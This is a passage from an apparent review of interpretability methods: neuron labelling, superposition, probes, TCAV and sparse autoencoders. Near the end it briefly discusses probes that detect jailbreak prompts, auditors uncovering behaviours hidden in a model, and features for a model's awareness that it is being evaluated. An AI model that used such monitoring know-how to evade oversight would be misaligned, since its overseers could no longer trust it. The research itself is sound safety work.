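RISE's map of the black sheep showed which part of the photograph mattered, but not what the classifier had responded to there. Researchers might be able to tell from the active neurons if they already knew, for example, that one neuron responds to black patches and another to long muzzles. DARPA's call included this idea when it proposed associating a network's nodes with concepts. This requires a way to name a neuron and a way to check that the name is right.

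### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of neurons in *Network Dissection*. They worked with convolutional networks and treated each filter, together with its activation map, as a single neuron or "unit". To build a visual dictionary, they combined several existing datasets into a collection of over 60,000 images. People had labelled these images, mostly pixel by pixel, with more than 1,000 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes.

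The method labels a unit in five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position in its map.
2. Choose a threshold so high that the unit exceeds it at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and call every pixel above the threshold active.
4. For each concept, compare the active pixels with the pixels that people marked. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.
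5. Find the concept with the highest score, and use it as the unit's label if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit has 300 active pixels in total, people marked 500 pixels as "dog", and 200 pixels are in both sets. Then 300 + 500 − 200 = 600 pixels are in at least one set, and

IoU = 200/600 ≈ 0.33

This is far above the cut-off, so the unit counts as a dog detector unless another concept scores higher.

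The cut-off is very low. In the same example, 31 shared pixels would have been enough, because 31/769 is just over 0.04, even though about 90% of the unit's active pixels would then lie outside any dog. The cut-off is low because step 2 limits a unit to 0.5% of positions, so if a concept covers 10% of all pixels, even a unit active only on that concept would score just 0.05. With such a low cut-off, the same label can be given to a unit that detects the concept well and to one that only weakly prefers it.

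Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human judgement on a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. People could describe what 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer responded to. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of those units, compared with 91% for a description written by another person. In the first layer, the acceptance rate for automatic labels was only 37%.

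*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the VGG-16 classifier. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer included detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network was trained only to name scenes, such as "kitchen" or "ski resort", without object labels, so it presumably developed object detectors because they help recognise scenes.

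Single neurons need not match concepts, since a layer could hold the same information with every neuron responding a little to everything. "Network Dissection" (2017) tested this by rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces its 256 activations with 256 mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts with their own detector fell sharply. So training had made individual neurons match concepts better than these mixtures did, at least in that network.

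The method can only find concepts in its dictionary. If a unit responds to something nobody marked, such as V-shaped outlines, the method gives it either no label or the name of an object that often contains a V.

### Switching off labelled neurons

A label means that a unit tends to be active where a concept appears, but the rest of the network might not use that unit. Researchers test this with an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal part of the network and observing the effect on the output. The simplest intervention sets the unit's activation to zero for every image.

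Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched off units in VGG-16 and measured how well it could tell ski resorts from other scenes, a test where guessing gives 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. Without the four units that mattered most to this class, it scored 64.0%, and without the top 20 it scored 53.5%. Its accuracy across all scene types barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 units and switched off the other 492, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts.

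The network relied mostly on 20 units to recognise a ski resort, and the labels of the most important ones, such as "snow", make sense. But the researchers picked these units by measuring how much accuracy fell without them, and only then looked at the labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that someone could have picked them from the labels alone.

Image generators allow a more direct test, because the effect of an intervention is visible in the picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) studied generative adversarial networks, which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image. In a generator that produced pictures of churches, switching off the units for trees removed trees from the pictures, and the generator filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had covered. In pictures of conference rooms, this procedure removed people, curtains and windows,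 but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. Perhaps the generator had other units that could draw a table, or perhaps it had learned that a conference room must have one.

The researchers also switched units on. Activating the door units at a spot on a wall added a door there, in a style that suited the building, but activating them in the sky usually did nothing. The label "door" was right in that these units could cause a door to appear, but it omits that the result also depended on how later layers processed the surroundings.

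Raytheon BBN, which led another of DARPA's teams, built a system that turned labelled neurons into sentences, so that users could read an explanation instead of looking at activations. Such a sentence is faithful only if the labels are accurate and the neurons it mentions influenced the answer. A user who sees only the sentence can't check either condition.

### Descriptions written by a language model

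Pixel-by-pixel marking doesn't work for text, and no fixed list covers everything a language model might respond to. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI therefore had one language model describe the neurons of another. The described neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately.

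The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation written next to each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one with no relation to the real activations scores about 0.

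Suppose a neuron's real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the activations predicted from its description are 0, 8, 0 and 0. The description misses a moderate activation, but the correlation is still 0.87. If the neuron instead responds equally to two unrelated things and the description mentions only one, the real activations might be 0, 8, 0 and 8. With the same predictions, the correlation falls to 0.58. So a neuron that responds to two unrelated things tends to score badly if its description covers only one, even if it describes that one perfectly.

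GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and then predicted the neuron's activations from that description. Only about 1.7% of the descriptions scored above 0.7, the level at which a description accounts for roughly half of the variation in the activations. This was a poor result. Where a neuron's score was low, GPT-4 may have written a bad description or made bad predictions from a good one, or the neuron may have had no short description.

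### One neuron, several meanings

By 2023 many researchers favoured the last of these explanations, largely because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

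A neuron that responds to both cats and cars undermines the methods above. If "cat" gets the highest IoU, Network Dissection labels the neuron "cat" and omits cars. Someone who relies on that label when the neuron activates on a photograph of a car will conclude that the network detected a cat. Switching the neuron off to study cats will also affect how the network processes cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one meaningful thing. Take a layer with two neurons that has to store three features, and point their directions 120 degrees apart:

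cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the first neuron's activation and the second number is the second neuron's. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results:

| Features present | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
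| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| cat, car and tree | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart, but this works well only if the features rarely occur together. When only a cat is present, the reading for the cat is 1 and the other two are each −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. When a cat and a car are present, the network still detects both, but at half strength. When all three features are present, their activations cancel out and the network detects none of them.

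Neither neuron in this example has a single meaning. All three features change the first neuron's activation, while the second neuron's activation rises for cars and falls for trees. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial features and found arrangements like this when each feature was rarely present. When features were present most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones separate and left out the rest.

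Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the intuition for why superposition would help a large network. With one concept per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and it needs many more. If real networks use superposition, naming single neurons is a mistake, because the features are combinations of neurons. Many researchers drew this conclusion and turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to split activations into such combinations.

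### The claim that neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had gone wrong. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's description project, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern networks have one main job and that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition.

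On this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. If so, the neuron should also respond to other pointed things. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate it, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shape" is therefore a better label than "cats and cars", which predicts none of these results.

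The label "V shape" may also be incomplete. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The label would be incomplete if the neuron responded more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally pointed object of another kind.

Cammarata's broader explanation for neurons with several meanings is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would probably call it polysemantic.

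The idea goes back to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, which describes research on the image model CLIP. One of CLIP's neurons responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The researchers found most neurons in one version of CLIP easy to interpret, and many of them, like this one, responded to several distinct cases of one theme.

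Recursive generalization and superposition make different predictions about a network that is short of neurons. Under superposition, it should pack unrelated things together. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found related things grouped together instead. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in large versions, separate neurons covered specific kinds. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same. This is better evidence than the V shape, because it concerns whole layers and could have come out the other way. However, it comes from one family of image classifiers, and a person judged which neurons were easy to interpret.

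For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in this kind of model can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

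Some neurons that seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of inputs turned out, on closer inspection, to have a single theme. In a post on his blog thezvi about the essay and the reactions to it, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the case of a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words beginning with "pr", and the Bengali text also fitted the pattern once translated. GPT-4 could hardly have worked this out in 2023 from a few passages and a column of numbers.

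### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Press coverage often set the 90% beside the 1.7% from 2023, but the two figures differ in almost every respect. Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL, the 2023 model, and Hindustan Times reports the result:

| Year | Network | What the researchers examined | What counted as readable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons | a description that scored above 0.7 at predicting activations | 1.7% |
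| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | a random sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles, in preliminary audits | one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

GPT-2 XL didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the whole increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. These figures can't show how much each contributed. Mowshowitz likewise argues that nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

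The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron. By the 2026 standard, the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" has one main function with offshoots. By the 2023 standard, a description that mentioned only "iy" would miss every "do it yourself" and might well score below 0.7. The 2026 figure also depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. It looks simpler if only the strong activations are counted. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against putting much weight on a single score.

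IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. The criticism is fair, because almost any two things have something in common, and an imaginative observer can find a theme for nearly any neuron. A theme is informative only if it predicts what the neuron will do on inputs the observer hasn't seen.

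### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's technical companion paper appeared on 10 November and includes tests of this kind. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents run experiments on a neuron and write a description, then tested the description in three ways:

- A judge model used it to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
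- A model used it to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Switching the neuron off damages the language model's predictions, and putting the simulated activations in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model used it to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because a rough description is enough to tell a passage about ships from random text. The 73% is more meaningful because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network gets from the neuron, and a vague theme wouldn't help much with that. However, the 73% covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

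They defend the focus on strong activations with another experiment. In their mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. So the weak activations that are hardest to describe seem to matter little, at least for average performance. Consistent with this, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found independently, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do.

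inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the experiment on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one has to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire figure also leaves out one expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai ranked that expert's neurons with the others, the model needed 12% of them to meet the same limit, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire had kept.

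This shows how little a readable neuron explains by itself, though it doesn't contradict the finding that single neurons are readable. A test of the 90% figure is still to come. If predicting one token takes 286,000 neurons, accurate labels for all of them would still not give a person a usable explanation. Lillicrap and Kording worried about exactly this situation, where every part can be inspected but no short account of the whole exists.

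Nanda's other objection is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labelling neurons one at a time would miss this because it can't reveal what a combination of them does.

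The choice of test passages creates a similar gap. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to look inside models mainly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks what kinds of text Goodfire used. The post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on these.

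### What a neuron adds to the output

All of these labels describe what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron does when it fires. Every layer in a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Each neuron has its own fixed list of numbers, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream.

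One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in passages about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in passages about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although it looks polysemantic judging by its inputs alone. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

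Many apparently polysemantic neurons may therefore be simple on the output side, but this doesn't fully eliminate superposition. The residual stream in GPT-2 XL has only 1,600 dimensions, and 307,200 neurons write to it, so their contributions have to overlap even if every neuron has a single meaning.

Researchers don't have to agree on what counts as one meaning to test whether neuron labels are good enough to use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had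 hidden in a model.

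## Finding concepts spread across many neurons

Even if most neurons have one main meaning, the concept a researcher wants to find may not have its own neuron. The network may represent it as a direction that combines many neurons, like the directions for cat, car and tree in the previous section. A single neuron is the special case where all but one of the direction's numbers are 0. Some methods start with a concept that a person has chosen and look for its direction. In others, an algorithm finds directions first, and people then work out what the directions mean.

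### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for a concept that researchers choose in advance. To test whether a layer of a language model contains information about whether a text is in French, they run French and non-French texts through the model, record the layer's activations and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights give the direction in activation space that separates them. If the classifier also sorts new texts correctly, the layer contains this information.

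The network might never use this information. In network A from the first section, the hidden layer keeps x1 and x2 separate, and the output is their sum. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 reads x1 − x2 from that layer, and for positive inputs the sign of this difference shows which is larger. But the network outputs 5 for both (2, 3) and (3, 2), so its output doesn't depend on which input is larger.

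A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in a language model called ELMo. As a check, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every occurrence of "dog", for example, had the same meaningless label. ELMo can't have represented these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

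| Probe | What it reads | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| with a hidden layer | ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| linear | ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| linear | an untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer was 0.1 points better on the real tags, but it also memorised random ones very well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe still scored 96.3% on the untrained layer (last row), which received ELMo's vectors for individual words but had learned nothing about how to combine them. The probe's higher selectivity on ELMo's second layer suggests that it relied less on recognising individual words there, although accuracy alone would make that layer seem to add almost nothing.

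*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The objection is fair, because the control task differs from the linguistic task in more than its random labels. But researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for judging a probe.

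Newer controls often target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. At the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes beat their controls.

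However, selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses the information. In network A, the probe for the larger input has nothing to memorise, but the information it finds is irrelevant to the output.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of the output. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), measures how sensitive a network's score for a class is to a concept:

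1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and some random pictures. In one case 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.
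4. For each picture x in a class, such as zebras, calculate how the class score h changes when the layer's activations a move slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∂h/∂a · v.
5. The TCAV score is the fraction of the pictures in the class for which S(x) is positive.

If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

In network A, the gradient of the output with respect to the two hidden neurons is (1, 1), and the direction for "x1 is larger" is (1, −1). The sensitivity is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which is correct. But a classifier trained on real examples would learn a slightly different direction, perhaps (1, −0.99). The sensitivity would then be 0.01 for every input, and because TCAV uses only the sign of the sensitivity, the score would be the maximum of 1.

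Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In network A, errors in both directions would make the score jump between 0 and 1, so the concept would fail. In their experiments, this check removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras at one layer. The check can't distinguish a weak influence from a strong one if both are consistent.

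The surviving scores mostly made sense. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Some revealed biases, such as the relevance of "female" to the class "apron".

A better test compares the scores with a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, which matched the TCAV scores. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the scores changed accordingly. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would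 give 50%. The experiment used only two kinds of saliency map, but it is more convincing than most comparisons because the right answer was approximately known.

Kim and colleagues also studied a model that grades an eye disease from 0 to 4 and often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. TCAV showed that aneurysms, which are more typical of grade 2, were raising the model's score for grade 1. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give aneurysms less weight.

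A concept vector captures whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be the concept itself. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, so a high "CEO" score might reflect the presence of suits.

TCAV also depends on someone thinking of the right concept. The Charles River team's system in DARPA's programme did too. According to Gunning and Aha, it probed networks for concepts that users had defined.

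### Oregon State's x-features

Another DARPA team, at Oregon State University, deliberately avoided human concepts, because a network might be working in a field where people don't have the right ones. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, attached a small extra network to a layer of 4,096 neurons in a bird classifier. For each species, it compressed the layer into five numbers, called x-features. Training gave it three goals:

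- A weighted sum of the x-features should reproduce the classifier's score for the species.
- The x-features should be able to rebuild some of the layer's activations. Without this goal, one x-feature could simply copy the score, which would explain nothing.
- The x-features should overlap as little as possible.

When Qi and colleagues replaced the real scores with the reproduced ones, the classifier gave the same answer for 99.99% of test images. For one picture of a European goldfinch, an x-feature that highlighted golden feathers contributed 63.1 to the score, and another that highlighted the red forehead contributed 15.2. People chose these descriptions after looking at heat maps.

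*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by the same team, later described the problems with x-features. An x-feature covered about 7 of the 15 labelled bird parts on average, partly because the heat maps were blurry and the labels on the head were crowded. More seriously, x-features merged things that people would keep apart, much as polysemantic neurons do. One highlighted the red spot on the heads of male downy woodpeckers but a different area on females, which lack the spot. A feature meaning "A or B" satisfies all three training goals, so training doesn't discourage it.

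### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder instead expands a layer into many more features than the layer has neurons, as superposition would require, but keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input.

The first half, the encoder, calculates an activation for each feature i from the layer's activations x:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, in proportion to their activations:

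x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights w, the directions d and the constants b to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ × |dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes each direction's length, |dᵢ|, because otherwise training could reduce it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

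Take the two-neuron layer from the previous section, which stored cat as (1, 0), car as (−0.5, 0.87) and tree as (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the autoencoder has learned these three directions, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. The encoder reads the features as before, with a ReLU removing negative readings. That produces the first and third rows of this table, while the second row shows another way to rebuild the same activation:

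| Layer's activations | Features (cat, car, tree) | Rebuilt | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat: (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cat: (1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| cat and car: (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The first two rows both rebuild the activations perfectly. With more directions than neurons, there are always many ways to do this, and the penalty pushes training toward the one with a single active feature. In the third row, the encoder finds the right two features but only at half strength, so the decoder's output is too small.

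The penalty also introduces a small error. In the first row, lowering the cat feature from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but cuts the penalty by 0.005, so training would push the feature slightly below its correct value.

The autoencoder learns features without labels for concepts such as "cat". After training, people or language models name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it, just as they do for neurons.

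### Anthropic's results of 2023 and 2024

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) tried this on a very small language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on 8 billion activations. One of the researchers then rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, while 0 meant the rater couldn't even guess what the neuron represented. The ratings covered weak activations as well as strong ones, which partly explains why neurons did so much worse here than in Cammarata's 2026 audits.

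One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using the feature.

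The features captured much but not all of what the layer did. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with ones rebuilt from the features, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. There was also no single correct list of features. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while one with 4,096 features had three and larger ones had more.

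In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

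The best-known feature activated on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. To test this interpretation, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered an unrelated question, and the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* then let the public talk to a model with the feature turned up.

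This kind of intervention is called steering. It is a good test of the feature's name because the researchers chose the name by looking at what activates the feature, then checked it where the feature would normally be inactive. But ten times the maximum is far beyond ordinary use, so the test shows what the feature can cause, not what it usually does.

The name is also too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already reported that the feature activates weakly for other landmarks. They argued that strong activations matter most because they affect the model most. Goodfire later made the same argument in defence of neurons.

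*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature for errors in code. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it also responded to other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. Turning the feature up made the model invent an error message for correct code. Turning it far down made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the mistake. Because both interventions had the effect that the feature's name predicts, they are stronger evidence for that name than a model talking about a bridge is for the name of a bridge feature.

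### The same scores for random networks

A few well-chosen features are not enough evidence about millions of others, so researchers rely on automated scores. Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps by randomising the network, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues did the same for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion learned numbers. They trained autoencoders on the normal models, on versions with random weights and on a control, a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token.

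For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance.

This happens because a random network still treats each word consistently. An autoencoder can find a feature that activates on one word, and the description "activates on this word" is accurate, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues confirmed that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. The usual score did not capture this difference between trained and random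 networks.

Heap and colleagues accepted that some features clearly come from training. They also noted that a random network performs a simple computation, which the autoencoder may be describing faithfully. Earlier results had been more favourable. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they found features for single words and others that made no sense to them. Heap and colleagues likewise found a bigger gap between trained and random networks in small models than in large ones.

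The strongest defence comes from interventions. An autoencoder is trained without information about what later layers do with a feature. If switching the feature on or off changes the output as we would expect from its name, that can't be just an artefact of the text. Bricken and colleagues made this argument in 2023, and it still holds for the features that researchers have tested this way, but it doesn't justify relying on the automated score.

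Good reconstruction isn't a reliable sign either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew what an autoencoder should find. In the paper's conference version, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation. Real activations may be easier or harder than artificial ones, but the 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude doesn't mean that the autoencoder had found 65% of the model's features.

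### Competing with simpler methods

Features that don't match the network's own features could still be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on some prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. They expected a classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

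Instead, the classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations, which were nearly perfect. Because of this result and related work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion over a wider range of tasks. Sparse autoencoders sometimes outperformed other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of other methods didn't reliably improve the results. They seemed promising for spotting mislabelled data and accidental correlations, until the researchers found simple methods that worked about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that this happened repeatedly, and that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to perform better than the simple methods.

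These results are serious because they come from people who had invested in the method. But they mostly test sparse autoencoders on a job that suits probes, where someone has already chosen the concept and collected labelled examples. A probe for harmful intent, for example, won't reveal other concepts that nobody thought to label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also cites earlier successes, including one study that used features to find and remove a bias in a classifier and another that found undesirable features in a model trained on people's preferences. It notes that each success concerns a single example and that the comparisons with other methods vary in rigour.

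Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders for this kind of discovery. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool for characterising important safety behaviours. The company's researchers find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look at which features were active. These may include features for distress or for the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. They can then use the same features as probes on other transcripts, or as parts of graphs that trace a computation.

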